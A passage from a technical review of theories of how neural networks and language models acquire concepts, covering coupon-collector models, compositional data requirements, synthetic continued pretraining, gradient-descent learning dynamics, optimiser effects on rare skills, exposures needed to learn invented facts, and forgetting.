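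Nayak and Varshney also prove a rule that Arora and Goyal take from experiments: as the computing budget grows, model size and training data should increase in equal proportion. This agrees with the rule found for Chinchilla. The proof assumes that the number of concepts a model can hold is proportional to its size. For a fixed budget, a model that is too small cannot hold enough concepts, while one that is too large has too few training texts to recover them. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) extends the graph to the computation a model uses to answer, which it treats as a random search through the skills the model has learned.

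### A data requirement for two-step tasks

Skill graphs do not specify what a skill consists of. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) instead study precisely defined tasks. In *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, they ask how much data a network needs if it can generalise only by substituting one familiar fragment for another.

Suppose Anna's mother and Ben's aunt are the same person, Carla, but no training example names her. The training data show that Anna's mother and Ben's aunt have the same birthplace and employer. A network can infer from this that the two descriptions are interchangeable. If the data also give the profession of Ben's aunt, the network can give the profession of Anna's mother, although that question never appeared in training.

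Chang and colleagues call two fragments equivalent if they have appeared in at least k shared contexts and have always led to the same output in them. An input is covered if a chain of substitutions between equivalent fragments connects it to a training example. Unlike in the coupon-collector model, covered inputs therefore include many that never appeared in training.

Their main theorem concerns inputs of three tokens from a vocabulary of v tokens. A random table turns the first two tokens into a hidden token, and another random table combines the hidden token with the third to give the answer. The two tables have 2v² entries, but there are v³ possible inputs. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of examples needed to cover every input built from table entries that the training data can show grows as

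n ≈ v^(2.5 − 0.5/k).

The exponent is 2 if one shared context is enough, 2.25 if two are needed, and close to 2.5 if k is large. The requirement lies between the number of table entries and the number of complete inputs. For k of 2 or more, the theorem also gives a matching lower bound, so training sets larger than v² but smaller than this requirement fail with high probability on at least some two-step tasks.

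A rough calculation explains the exponent:

1. If the training set contains a share ρ = n/v³ of all inputs, two fragments share about vρ² contexts.
2. When this number is small, they share at least k contexts with a probability of order (vρ²)^k.
3. About v fragments lead to each hidden token, and substitutions can connect them only if each fragment has roughly one link or more. This requires v × (vρ²)^k ≈ 1.
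4. Solving for ρ and multiplying by v³ gives the formula.

Step 3 is essentially the cluster threshold from Nayak and Varshney's theory, applied to fragments instead of skills. Connecting every fragment takes somewhat more than one link per fragment, which accounts for some of the logarithmic factors.

### What the transformers did

Chang and colleagues trained GPT-2-style transformers from scratch on random tables. With 50 tokens, if one shared context is enough to treat two fragments as equivalent, 5,000 examples covered every test input whose necessary table entries had appeared in training. The networks needed about 20,000 examples to answer nearly all of those inputs correctly. In a run with 10,000 examples, the network learned inputs backed by many shared contexts early, but improved slowly on those with few, even over 50,000 passes through the data. This supports the idea that a network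 needs repeated evidence before it treats two fragments as equivalent.

Accuracy on inputs outside the covered set stayed at the chance level of 1 in 50. This result is less informative, because those inputs depended on random table entries that never appeared in training, so no learner could have done better.

The researchers tested the growth rate by measuring how many examples the networks needed to exceed 99% accuracy at different vocabulary sizes. The fitted exponent was 2.26, and it was stable across models with 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters, so using a larger network did not remove the need for data.

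The exponent is very close to the theoretical value for k = 2, but this is only a loose test, because the theory does not specify how many shared contexts a transformer needs, and any exponent from 2 up to 2.5 would have fitted some k. Over a range as small as 50 to 200 tokens, a single logarithmic factor, ln v, would also raise the apparent exponent by about 0.2. Three-step tasks gave a higher exponent, 2.58, though the theorem does not cover them.

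Substitution works less well when one token affects the answer in two ways. In another task, the second token helps determine the hidden token and also enters the final step directly, so two fragments with the same hidden token are interchangeable only if they also share the second token. The networks failed to generalise fully even with 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 possible examples. One network reached 96% accuracy after 36,000 passes through the data, but its internal activity still grouped inputs by the hidden token and the second token together, which means it had learned many separate cases when a single rule would have been enough.

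Training the networks to write out the hidden tokens before the answer, a form of chain-of-thought training, reduced the exponent for three-step tasks from 2.58 to 1.76. The amount of data required then grew at nearly the same rate for tasks with two, three and five steps, presumably because each step had become a separate lookup. Performance on the task with two routes improved but remained imperfect.

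### Putting the combinations into the data

If a network does not combine facts by itself, one remedy is to write the combinations into its training texts. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024) introduced EntiGraph, which does this for small collections of documents. A language model picks out the people, places and other entities in a document, then writes new texts about how they are related. The researchers used GPT-4 to turn 1.3 million tokens of articles and books into 455 million tokens of synthetic text, then trained Llama 3 8B on the result.

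Their mathematical model treats every relation between two entities as a fact to memorise. With V entities, each of the V(V − 1) ordered relations appears in the original documents with probability λ/V, where λ is greater than 1. At each step, the generator picks a random pair of entities, x and y, and looks for a chain of stated relations from x to y. If it finds one, it writes a text that relates x to every entity along the chain, including y. The trained model memorises each of these relations the first time it sees it. It never combines two relations itself, because the generator has already done so.

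The result is a coupon collection with unequal weights, even though the generator picks all pairs with equal probability. Entities close to x lie on the chains to many other entities, so their relations to x come up often. Relations to distant entities may come up only when the generator picks that exact pair. Each relation has its own exponential learning curve, and the share known after t steps is approximately

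p + C × (1 − Σ μ_k(1 − a_k)^t).

Here p is the share stated in the original documents, C sets the final level, a_k is the chance that one step teaches a relation of type k, and μ_k is the share of relations of that type. C equals the share of pairs that a chain can connect, which again depends on the clusters. With λ = 3, C is 0.94², or about 88%. The other relations do not follow from the documents, so no amount of synthetic text can supply them.

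The researchers also prove upper and lower bounds on the curve. The lower bound is the ordinary coupon-collector curve that would result if each step taught only the pair the generator picked. The upper bound rises faster by a factor of about ln V/ln λ, the typical length of a chain. For 100 entities and λ = 3, this factor is about 4. Between the bounds, the curve has three phases: rapid growth, slower and roughly logarithmic growth, and a plateau.

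In the experiment, Llama answered multiple-choice questions about the documents without access to them. Its accuracy rose from 39.5% to 56.2%, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of synthetic text. A mixture of exponentials fitted the measurements closely, but this is weak support for the model because the formula has many adjustable weights and rates. Hutter's power law is also a sum of exponentials, so the curve alone cannot show which account is right. Accuracy was still rising at 455 million tokens, so the experiment did not test the predicted plateau.

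The comparisons with other training texts are more informative. Training Llama on the original documents alone made it slightly worse, and training on paraphrases of them helped much less than training on the same amount of EntiGraph text, so repeated exposure to the same statements was evidently not enough. Some of the gain could have come from knowledge that GPT-4 already had, but not all of it, because GPT-4 scored only 51.3% without the documents.

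## The optimisation account: gradient descent sets the pace

Every account so far treats a concept as learned once it has appeared often enough in the data, alone or combined with others. In the optimisation account, learning also depends on how much each example changes the network's parameters. The change is small, and its size depends on the gradient, which measures how the loss responds to a small adjustment of each parameter. A concept with a weak gradient may therefore appear many times before the network's answers improve. The delay also depends on the difficulty of the concept and what the network has already learned. The threshold of m exposures assumed in the collecting theories therefore needs an explanation.

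### The S-shaped growth of one association

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, study a network simple enough to solve exactly. The input names an item, such as a canary, and the output lists its properties. Two layers of adjustable weights connect the input to the output with no nonlinear step, which makes this a deep linear network. The correlations between items and properties split into separate *modes*, each of which links a group of items to a group of properties. The strength s of a mode measures how much of the data it accounts for.

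If the weights start small and the inputs are uncorrelated, each mode develops on its own. We can therefore treat one mode as a tiny network with two weights, w₁ and w₂, whose product a is the strength learned so far. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the remaining error, s − a, multiplied by the other weight:

τ × dw₁/dt = w₂(s − a) and τ × dw₂/dt = w₁(s − a).

Here t is training time, and τ is a constant that is inversely proportional to the learning rate, the setting that scales every adjustment. When the two weights are equal, these equations combine into

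τ × da/dt = 2a(s − a).

Growth is slow at first because a is small, and slow at the end because little error remains. If a₀ is the starting value, the solution is the logistic curve

a(t) = s / (1 + (s/a₀ − 1)e^(−2st/τ)).

A mode that starts at a small value ε comes within ε of its full strength s after a time of about (τ/s) × ln(s/ε). A mode twice as strong therefore takes roughly half as long.

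With s = 1 and a₀ = 0.001, the mode takes 2.4τ to reach 10% of its strength and another 2.2τ to reach 90%. Reducing a₀ to one millionth lengthens the first stage to 5.8τ but leaves the second unchanged. Prior knowledge shortens learning, so a network that starts with a tenth of the association in place reaches half strength after 1.1τ, compared with 3.5τ from a₀ = 0.001.

A network with a single layer of weights can represent the same functions, but its learning curve has no plateau. Its error shrinks exponentially from the first step, at the same rate for every mode. The S-shape therefore comes from multiplying the weights of two layers. A fixed threshold of several exposures also produces an S-shaped curve, so we cannot infer the cause from the shape alone.

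Saxe and colleagues illustrate the modes with a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Suppose all four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own. The mode that separates animals from plants is about 1.7 times as strong as the one that separates the canary from the salmon, so the network learns it in just under 60% of the time the other takes. All four items are equally common, and a collector would have every fact after seeing each item once, but the network still learns the broad distinction first because more of the data supports it.

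In a single pass through the data, halving the learning rate doubles the number of examples needed to learn a mode. A collecting theory with a fixed m does not predict this effect.

### Five parity skills and 800 examples each

Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, apply the same mathematics to the parity task from the quantization model. Their model has a ready-made function for each skill that gives the correct parity, and training only has to raise the strength of that function, which is again a product of two parameters. Each example shows one skill, so the skills do not interfere. The strength R_k of skill k, as a share of its target S, is

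R_k/S = 1 / (1 + (S/R_k(0) − 1)e^(−2η(d_k/D)ST)),

where R_k(0) is the starting strength, η is the learning rate, T is training time, and d_k is the number of the D training examples that show skill k. This is the logistic curve of the deep linear network with the skill's frequency built into its speed. A skill that is half as common takes twice as long.

Under Zipf weights, the model reproduces the quantization model's exponents for training time, data and network size. Nam and colleagues add an exponent of α/(2 + α) for computation, measured as training time multiplied by network size. With α = 0.4, halving the excess loss takes 64 times as much computation.

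The exponents for time and data are equal but have different causes. With limited training time, the model fails to learn rare skills because their gradients are weak. With limited data, it fails to learn the skills that never appear in the training set, since even one example is enough if training continues long enough. A skill that appears once in D examples supplies only 1/D of the gradient, so the training time it needs grows in proportion to D, and a single pass over the data is typically too short to learn it.

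Real networks have to learn the parity functions from data, so Nam and colleagues trained a two-layer network on a single skill, the parity of three particular bits out of 32, and fitted three constants. The network learned 22 times more slowly than the simplified model, needed about 800 examples of the skill, and used about four hidden neurons to express it. With these constants fixed, the model predicted fairly well when a network trained on five skills would acquire each one.

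A skill can appear in the training data long before the network learns it. In the five-skill experiment, with α = 0.6, the rarest skill makes up about 4.5% of the examples. It first appears after 22 draws on average, but it takes about 17,700 draws to supply the 800 examples the network needed. By the same reasoning as for the original parity subtasks, a perfect learner could identify the right three bits from about 13 examples, so the delay is not due to a lack of information. The network needed roughly 60 times as many, a factor that presumably depends on the architecture and training settings as well as the task.

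The model differs from real networks in two ways. It predicts that 400 examples, half the requirement, produce 29% of the full strength, whereas real networks learn less from a few examples and then improve more abruptly. Nam and colleagues suggest that a network treats a few examples of a rare skill as noise in the common ones. If so, the threshold for one skill depends on which others are in the data, and the skills are not fully separate. Real networks also take longer to perfect a skill than the model predicts, because several neurons contribute to it and each follows its own S-shaped curve.

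In a transformer trained on five skills with α = 0.9, the time at which skill k emerged grew as k^1.9, as the model predicts. The fifth skill therefore took about 21 times as long to emerge as the first.

### Optimisers that speed up rare concepts

The rule that learning time is proportional to 1/p_k depends on the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into parameter changes. Plain gradient descent changes each parameter in proportion to its gradient, so a concept that supplies a tenth of the gradient progresses a tenth as fast. Adam, a popular optimiser, divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its recent size. In the extreme case, SignGD uses only the sign of each gradient and moves every parameter by the same amount.

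In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compare these optimisers using their Geometry model. Each skill is a direction in parameter space, and the network's level in a skill is the distance it has moved in that direction. They simulated two skills at right angles in a space of 1,000 parameters. With plain gradient descent, the time needed to learn the rarer skill grew roughly as 1/p. With SignGD, as that skill became rarer, the time levelled off at about twice that needed for the common skill. Adam's results fell in between.

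SignGD has this effect because the common skill's larger gradient at first determines the sign of the update for almost every parameter. The rare skill makes little progress until the common one is nearly complete and its gradient has shrunk. The rare skill then determines the signs and advances at full speed, because the step size does not depend on the gradient's size. Liu and colleagues call this the Domino effect. They also observed it in a real two-layer network trained with Adam on two parity tasks, one ten times as common as the other. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn, rather than ten times as long.

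The Resource model reduces this competition to one equation for each skill. If u_i is the share of skill i still to be learned, then

du_i/dt = −η × p_i u_i / (Σ p_j u_j + N₀).

The numerator is the skill's own gradient, and the sum in the denominator is the total gradient of all the skills. N₀ represents effort wasted on noise. When N₀ is zero, adding up the equations shows that total skill grows at the constant rate η, even if only rare skills remain. The skills advance in the same proportions as under plain gradient descent, but the effective learning rate grows as the remaining gradient shrinks. For two skills, the equation gives these times for the rarer one to be 99% learned, as multiples of the time for the common one.

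| Weight of the rarer skill | Plain gradient descent | Resource model without waste |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 9 | 1.4 |
| 5% | 19 | 1.7 |
| 1% | 99 | 1.9 |

The Domino model simplifies this further by assuming no waste and weights that differ enormously. The network then learns the skills strictly one after another, each in the same time t₀, so it completes skill k at time k × t₀, whatever the skill's frequency.

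### New exponents for the quantization model

If learning time is proportional to rank instead of 1/p_k, the number of concepts learned grows in proportion to the number of training steps. The excess loss then falls as a power law in training steps with exponent α, the same exponent as for network size, whereas the quantization model predicts α/(1 + α). With α = 0.4, the exponent is 0.40 instead of 0.29, so halving the excess loss takes 5.7 times as many steps instead of 11 times as many.

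This helps explain a discrepancy in the original parity experiment, where Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.45 for steps. The Domino value is closer to that measurement, and the finite list of subtasks could account for some of the remaining gap. When Liu and colleagues repeated the task with four settings of Adam, the exponents varied with the settings. For the best-performing settings, the exponents mostly lay between the two predictions and matched neither exactly.

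The Resource model may explain why real networks fall in between, although Liu and colleagues do not draw this conclusion. In their formula for learning time, waste adds a term proportional to N₀/p_k. This term is small for common concepts, so the Domino rule holds approximately, but it dominates for sufficiently rare ones, which follow the old 1/p_k rule. With α = 0.4 and N₀ equal to a tenth of the initial total gradient, the waste term exceeds the other term from about rank 110. Smaller batches and higher learning rates increase N₀ in the simulations, so they should make the waste term dominate for more common concepts too.

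The Geometry model also produces an exponent of about 0.34 for network size when weights are proportional to 1/k, as word frequencies roughly are. This matches the published value for the Chinchilla language models. The quantization and Domino models predict an exponent of zero, but that prediction assumes an infinite list of concepts, and the simulation used 1,000. A network that learned one concept per dimension from the same list, most common first, would show an exponent of about 0.37 between 10 and 250 dimensions. The match is therefore weak evidence about how skills interact.

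### When several next words are possible

The models above use squared error, but language models train on cross-entropy loss, which changes how learning ends. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* analyses the last layer of a language model when b different tokens are equally likely to follow a context. After "the cat sat on the", for example, the next word could be "mat", "floor" or "couch".

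Sampling sets one limit on how soon a network can be trained on every continuation of a context. This limit, known from the coupon-collector problem, is the same for every optimiser. If a context has ten equally likely continuations, it must appear 29 times on average before each continuation has occurred at least once. If it has a hundred, it must appear 519 times on average.

Optimisation adds separate delays. To isolate them, the paper assumes that each training step uses the exact next-token probabilities, which removes sampling noise. The excess loss at first falls at a rate of 1/b, because each correct token receives only a share of the gradient. Late in training, it is about b/t, where t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. When training uses one sampled token at a time, as real training does, sampling noise adds a permanent error of η(b − 1)/(4b) for a constant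 learning rate η.

The b/t term applies even when only one answer is possible. The gradient on a fact is proportional to the probability the network still gives to wrong answers, so it shrinks as the network improves. In the birthplace task, with a learning rate of 1 and no interference between facts, the loss on one fact falls from 4 bits to about a third of a bit after seven exposures and about 0.02 bits after seventy. By comparison, the coupon-collector formula predicts an average loss of 0.004 bits after 7,000 draws, an average of seven per person. With this kind of training, the loss would have a power-law tail with an exponent of 1 even if all facts were equally common, whereas the collecting model predicts an exponential tail.

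When a fact has several possible answers, the slope of the late curve cannot distinguish the two causes, because an ideal statistician who estimates b probabilities from t samples also has an error of order b/t once every token has appeared. A fact with one certain answer makes them easier to distinguish, because the statistician's error is zero after one exposure.

The researchers tested the theory on a small transformer trained on about 100 million words of artificial text, in which each word depended only on the previous two. Among equally common contexts, the more ambiguous ones had higher excess loss. More training steps helped all contexts about equally, as the theory predicts for late training. Replacing sampled words with the exact probabilities helped mainly on ambiguous contexts, which suggests that sampling noise is one cause. The researchers did not see the early slowdown, presumably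 because even their shortest run was too long to show it.

A comparison of two OLMo-2 language models on natural text showed the same relation between ambiguity and error. The comparison is weaker evidence because it had to use the larger model's probabilities in place of the true ones and rely on estimates of how often each context occurs.

### Skills that depend on other skills

A network can also be slow to learn a concept because it lacks the features that the concept builds on. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) starts from the view that networks compute complex features from simpler ones, in circuits. If this is right, examples of an advanced skill may have little effect until the network has learned the simpler features.

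Liu and colleagues tested the idea with three parity tasks on the same 32-bit inputs. The first task used bits 1 and 2, the second used bits 3 and 4, and the third used all four. Every example included the answers to all three, so the data covered every task from the start. The network began to learn the third task only after it had mastered the other two. Parity becomes exponentially harder to learn as the number of bits grows, so the researchers checked whether difficulty alone explained the delay. They replaced the third task with the parity of bits 5 to 8, which is equally difficult but shares no bits with the first two. The network learned this version much later than the original. Frequency and difficulty were the same in both cases, so the simpler skills must have helped, although the experiment does not show how the network used them.

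Liu and colleagues represent prerequisites in the Resource model by multiplying a skill's rate of learning by a gate, (1 − u₁)^γ × (1 − u₂)^γ, which is closed until the network starts to learn both earlier skills. In simulations, rarer skills earlier in a chain delay a common skill at the end, so frequency no longer determines the order. A strict prerequisite needs a large exponent. The exponent they give, γ = 0.01, does not fit their description of the gate, because the gate is already more than 95% open when each prerequisite is 10% learned.

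### Features that form before the loss falls

A network can be learning even while its loss curve is flat. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on ten tasks with known algorithms, such as binary addition and breadth-first search, a method of exploring a set of connected points. Each model saw each training example only once. In six tasks, the loss fell slowly or barely at all over a wide range of computing budgets, then dropped quickly. The researchers measured the loss itself, so pass-or-fail scoring cannot explain this pattern.

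To look for hidden progress, they trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a particular quantity from the network's internal activity. For addition, one quantity was the carry, the digit passed from one column to the next. The probes could predict carries for the early columns before the loss dropped, and did so better than probes trained on an untrained network. Naidu and colleagues call these *quiet features*. They suggest that the loss stays high because a few correct steps help little until the network has learned the rest of the procedure.

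They then removed individual features from networks that had learned the tasks. Removing the carry raised the loss on 16-bit addition from less than one billionth to 0.03, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. In breadth-first search, removing the record of points waiting to be explored raised the loss from 0.001 to 0.13. But removing one quiet feature, a digit of the first number, made no difference for 16-bit addition or multiplication, though it did for longer additions.

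The removals show that the trained networks used most of these features, but they do not prove that the early features caused the later drop. With the largest computing budgets, many quiet features became harder to read again after the drop, so the final networks may represent the same information differently. The features did not always appear in the algorithm's order, and some appeared at the same time as others that depend on them. A theory in which networks learn each skill only after all its prerequisites is therefore too rigid for these tasks.

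Almost every addition problem contains carries, which is a difficulty for a collecting theory. During the plateau, the network had seen the rule at work many times, and the probes suggest that it had partly learned it, but neither the exposure nor the partial learning was visible in the loss.

### The collectors' reply

Collectors can accept all of this and still argue that sampling sets a minimum learning time, because no optimiser can teach a network an arbitrary fact that has never appeared in the data. The Domino rule therefore cannot hold indefinitely in a single pass. A rare concept of rank k appears after about 1/p_k draws, and this wait grows faster than k. Suppose α = 0.4, the Domino rule predicts one new concept per 1,000 training examples, and each concept needs at least 18 exposures, the minimum for the original parity subtasks. From about rank 1,350 onwards, examples of each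 new concept arrive too slowly to sustain that pace, and sampling again limits the rate of learning.

The floor also limits what the Domino model can explain about language models. Liu and colleagues note that the original Chinchilla analysis gave exponents of 0.34 for model size and 0.28 for data, while a later reanalysis gave 0.34 and 0.37. They see the later, nearly equal exponents as closer to the Domino prediction. But these data exponents are for the amount of text, not the number of training steps. If concepts have Zipf weights and a network cannot infer the ones it has not seen, no optimiser can keep the data exponent above α/(1 + α), which is 0.25 for α = 0.34. A higher exponent must have another cause, such as concepts that help the network infer one another, or a network that uses its parameters less efficiently than the theory assumes.

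Supporters of the collector account can also reply that a concept's frequency affects its gradient. Under plain gradient descent, the time needed to learn a concept is proportional to 1/p_k, as is the wait for its m-th exposure. The two accounts then predict the same exponent, so a loss curve is not enough to distinguish them. To do that, an experimenter has to keep the data fixed and change the training. Coverage stays the same, so any change in the order or speed of learning must come from optimisation.

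In the first of two further experiments by Liu and colleagues, a network had to square two numbers, x and y, where y was zero in 99% of the examples. An ordinary network learned to square x first and y later. When the researchers gave each number its own part of the network, this sequence disappeared, so the delay for y had come largely from competition for shared parameters.

The second experiment used GPT-2 small, an early language model. The researchers gave more weight to words on which the loss was high, assuming that these words tend to involve rarer skills. Doing this for the first 2,000 of 10,000 steps lowered the loss faster than ordinary training. Continuing longer reduced the benefit and could slow training, perhaps because some words are unpredictable however often the model sees them.

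## How many exposures does a concept need, and is it kept?

If each training step changes a network only slightly, the number of exposures a concept needs, m, has to be measured. Researchers can measure it with invented facts, because they control how often each fact appears and know the network could not have learned it earlier. The experiments rule out a collector that learns everything at first sight and forgets nothing. Their estimates of m range from about ten to a thousand, depending on what else the network is learning and what counts as knowing a fact.

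### Ten exposures or a thousand

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained GPT-2-type networks from scratch on biographies of up to 20 million invented people. Each biography gives six details, such as a birth date and an employer, in sentences whose wording and order vary. These details contain about 47.6 bits of information per person. After 1,000 exposures to each person, the best networks had stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. After 100 exposures, the best had stored about 1 bit per parameter.

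These storage figures also show that m depends on how much room the network has. With 1,000 exposures, networks learned almost everything if the data contained no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, and Allen-Zhu and Li report a similar pattern in their other settings. The names and details of 100,000 people contain about 5.8 million bits, so a network with 3.2 million parameters can learn them in 1,000 exposures. A network about twice that size should need only about 100. The quantization model treats network size and the exposure threshold as separate limits, so it does not predict this trade-off.

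Other facts in the data can raise m much further. Allen-Zhu and Li filled seven-eighths of the training text with biographies of 100 million other people, most of whom appeared once or not at all. With 100 exposures to each useful biography, the network stored about 20 times less about those people than it had without the extra text. Even with 1,000 exposures, it stored 1.3 times less than it had with 100 exposures and no extra text. When the extra text instead repeated biographies of the same 1,000 people, it did no harm. Marking every useful biography with a special token shrank the reduction at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2.

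Ordinary web text seems to interfere less. In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) mixed biographies of 20,000 invented people into a billion tokens of educational web pages and varied the number of exposures from 1 to 256. Networks rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer, and recall rose from 20% to 80% between about 10 and 100 exposures. The network had 42.5 million parameters, ample room for these facts. The web pages also looked nothing like biographies, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li's extra text had the same form as the useful text.

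Lu and Zhang compare recall with the exposures each fact actually received, and recall rises gradually. A fixed threshold m would instead produce a vertical step, with no facts known below it and all facts known above it. Novikov's assumption that each exposure succeeds with a constant probability fits better. With a probability of 2%, recall would reach 20% after 11 exposures and 80% after 80. At that rate, the loss in the 1,000-person birthplace task would halve every 35,000 draws instead of every 693. The fit is imperfect, because a constant 2% would already give 15% recall at eight exposures. Thresholds that differ from fact to fact would also produce a gradual rise.

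Lu and Zhang's experiment mainly tested training with 4-bit numbers, which saves computation but makes each step less accurate. Compared with 16-bit training, their simulated 4-bit training needed 1.32 times as many exposures for the same recall when the data contained only biographies, and 1.52 times as many in web text. The final test losses differed by only about 0.5% and 2%. Adding random noise to the gradients in 16-bit training reproduced part of this increase in exposures. The same fact can therefore need more exposures because training is noisier, and this may barely change test loss.

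A higher estimate of the storage limit has also appeared since 2024. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites the earlier figure of 2 bits per parameter alongside a 2025 estimate of about 3.6 bits for GPT-style models. The 2025 estimate covers memorisation in general, not only facts, so it does not directly contradict the earlier one.

### Reciting a sentence and answering a question

Lu and Zhang tested recall by giving the network the opening of a sentence pattern from its training and checking the first token of the answer. A network can pass this test and still fail to answer a question about the same fact. Allen-Zhu and Li tested for this by training networks on biographies, fine-tuning them on questions about half of the people, and then asking about the other half. The networks could have learned the answers about the second half only from the biographies. When the biographies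 varied in wording, the networks could answer questions about most of what they had memorised.

Allen-Zhu and Li's earlier work found, however, that when each person has a single biography in fixed wording, networks memorise the text but can answer almost no questions about it. In their later experiments, fixed biographies repeated 1,000 times filled nearly as much storage as varied ones. A thousand exposures can therefore be enough for a network to recite a sentence but not to use the fact in it, and further repetition of the same words may never change that.

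*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) found a milder version of this problem. Models trained on repeated statements of a fact often gave approximately correct answers. But they scored lower than models trained on varied examples when a question required them to apply the fact, combine it with another or reason about a counterfactual.

In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), models with 360 million parameters were trained on invented facts during pretraining, the long initial training on general text. Their accuracy on multiple-choice questions about these facts rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, quickly up to about 300 and hardly at all beyond about 1,000.

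In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tracked the difference between reciting and generalising step by step. They resumed pretraining the 1- and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo, an open language model, from saved checkpoints. They inserted passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars, into the ordinary training text, either once or ten times at intervals of 100 steps.

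After each exposure, the model gave a higher probability to the correct ending of a test sentence. The gain was largest for a sentence copied from the passage, smaller for a paraphrase, and smallest for a conclusion that required several sentences from the passage. When the researchers reworded the passage at every exposure, the gap between the copied sentence and the paraphrase almost disappeared. They did not check which answers the model would generate, so m cannot be read directly from these gains.

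### A delay that all facts share

A threshold can also arise before the network can store facts efficiently. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained a transformer with 44 million parameters on similar biographies and tested it on each person using wordings it had never seen for that person. The network first learned how common each town, university or employer was overall. Its loss then stayed flat for a long time before it began to learn facts about individuals.

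The length of this plateau was almost proportional to the number of people. With twice as many people, each one appears half as often, so the number of exposures per person by the end of the plateau stays roughly constant, as a theory with a fixed m would predict.

However, a further experiment points to a different cause. Zucchet and colleagues recorded a trained network's attention patterns, which determine how strongly it draws on each earlier word, and imposed them on a new network. The new network had no plateau. During a normal plateau, the network is apparently still learning to connect a detail such as a birthplace with the person's name. Until it can, errors in its answers do little to correct what it stores about that person.

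The researchers also found that the plateau became shorter when some people appeared more often than others. It was shortest when the frequency of the k-th most common person was proportional to k raised to a power between −0.6 and −0.8. Training on a small group first and then on everyone increased the knowledge stored in the final network, particularly when there were many people to learn. In these networks, extra sentences about Anna reduced the number needed to learn about Ben, because sentences about either person help to build the same recall mechanism. This could not happen if every fact had its own separate threshold.

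### How inserted facts fade

In Chang and colleagues' experiment, the gain from an exposure began to fade as soon as the model returned to other text. They fitted a straight line to the decline against the logarithm of training time. The 7-billion-parameter model lost between 14% and 26% of the peak gain with each tenfold increase in the time since the last exposure, depending on the checkpoint and the test. Gains from exact copies generally faded somewhat faster than gains from reworded passages.

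Extending the lines to zero suggests that the gains would vanish after 72 billion to 1.1 trillion tokens. Chang and colleagues infer that a fact must reappear within this "learnability threshold", or the model will lose each gain before the next exposure and never learn the fact, however long training lasts.

This inference goes far beyond the measurements. The researchers followed the model for about 1,500 steps, or 6.3 billion tokens, after the last insertion, and even the earliest projected zero is more than ten times further away than that. They also call the decline a power law, although a straight line against the logarithm of time is a different formula. A true power law never reaches zero. If gains add up, and each fades as t^(−b) with b no greater than 1, the total gain from regular exposures grows without limit at any interval, so every regularly recurring fact would eventually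 pass any fixed threshold. The data show that rare facts are at a disadvantage, but not that a strict cut-off exists.

How quickly a memorised sentence fades seems to depend more on the number of updates than on the amount of text. When the researchers reduced the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128, its projected lifetime in the middle checkpoint fell from about 105 billion tokens to 2.8 billion. In training steps, it fell only from about 25,000 to 10,800, because each step used a sixteenth of the text. The comparison is rough because they also reset the optimiser for the smaller batches.

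Forgetting can be much more abrupt when the old facts stop appearing altogether. Zucchet and colleagues trained a network on biographies of one population, then fine-tuned it on biographies of new people. Its performance on the old population collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new one. Mixing in old biographies reduced the damage but did not prevent the initial drop. Attention patterns remained stable, and a small network without attention behaved similarly. The new facts therefore probably overwrote stored associations and left the recall mechanism intact.

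### Collectors that lose coupons

Suppose that the network learns each concept at first sight but loses every known concept with a small probability q at each draw. The resulting balance is simple enough to work out directly. The calculation is new and illustrative, and it uses no measured value of q. If the network knows a share s of K equally common concepts, the next draw adds 1 − s new concepts on average, while forgetting removes about qKs. Gains and losses balance when

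s = 1/(1 + qK).

With K = 1,000 and q = 0.0001, the long-run share is 91%. In the birthplace task, the test loss would settle at about 0.36 bits instead of continuing towards zero. The number of concepts known at any one time cannot exceed 1/q, or 10,000 in this example, however many are added, so forgetting limits knowledge much as a shortage of parameters would.

Forgetting reduces the share of concepts a network retains far more when learning is slow. If each exposure succeeds with probability w, the long-run share becomes 1/(1 + qK/w). With the 2% success rate that roughly fits Lu and Zhang's recall curve, the same q gives a share of only 17%.

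Cruciani and Dudeja analyse this kind of forgetting as the "careless" coupon collector. Their exact formula for the long-run share is (1 − q)/(1 − q + qK), which also gives 91%. They prove that when q is of order 1/K, the share stays close to this level for a time that grows exponentially with K. For the example with 1,000 concepts, their approximation gives a wait of about 10^41 draws for a complete collection, compared with 7,485 when nothing is lost. To keep the wait close to the no-loss value, q must be well below (ln K)/K², which is about 0.000007 for 1,000 concepts.

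*The Clumsy Coupon Collector's Problem* (Attrill and Garoni, 2026) studies a collector who can lose a coupon only when its type is drawn. Each draw either adds a copy of that type or, with probability p, removes all collected copies of that type. The table compares the two collectors for 1,000 equally common types, using the formulas in the two papers. In the long run, the clumsy collector holds an average share of 1 − p of the types, because that is the chance that the latest draw of a given type added a copy.

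| Probability of loss | Careless: long-run share | Careless: draws until complete | Clumsy: long-run share | Clumsy: draws until complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 91% | about 10^41 | 99.99% | 7,600 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | about 10^301 | 99.9% | 8,800 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.9% | about 10^2050 | 90% | about 10^47 |

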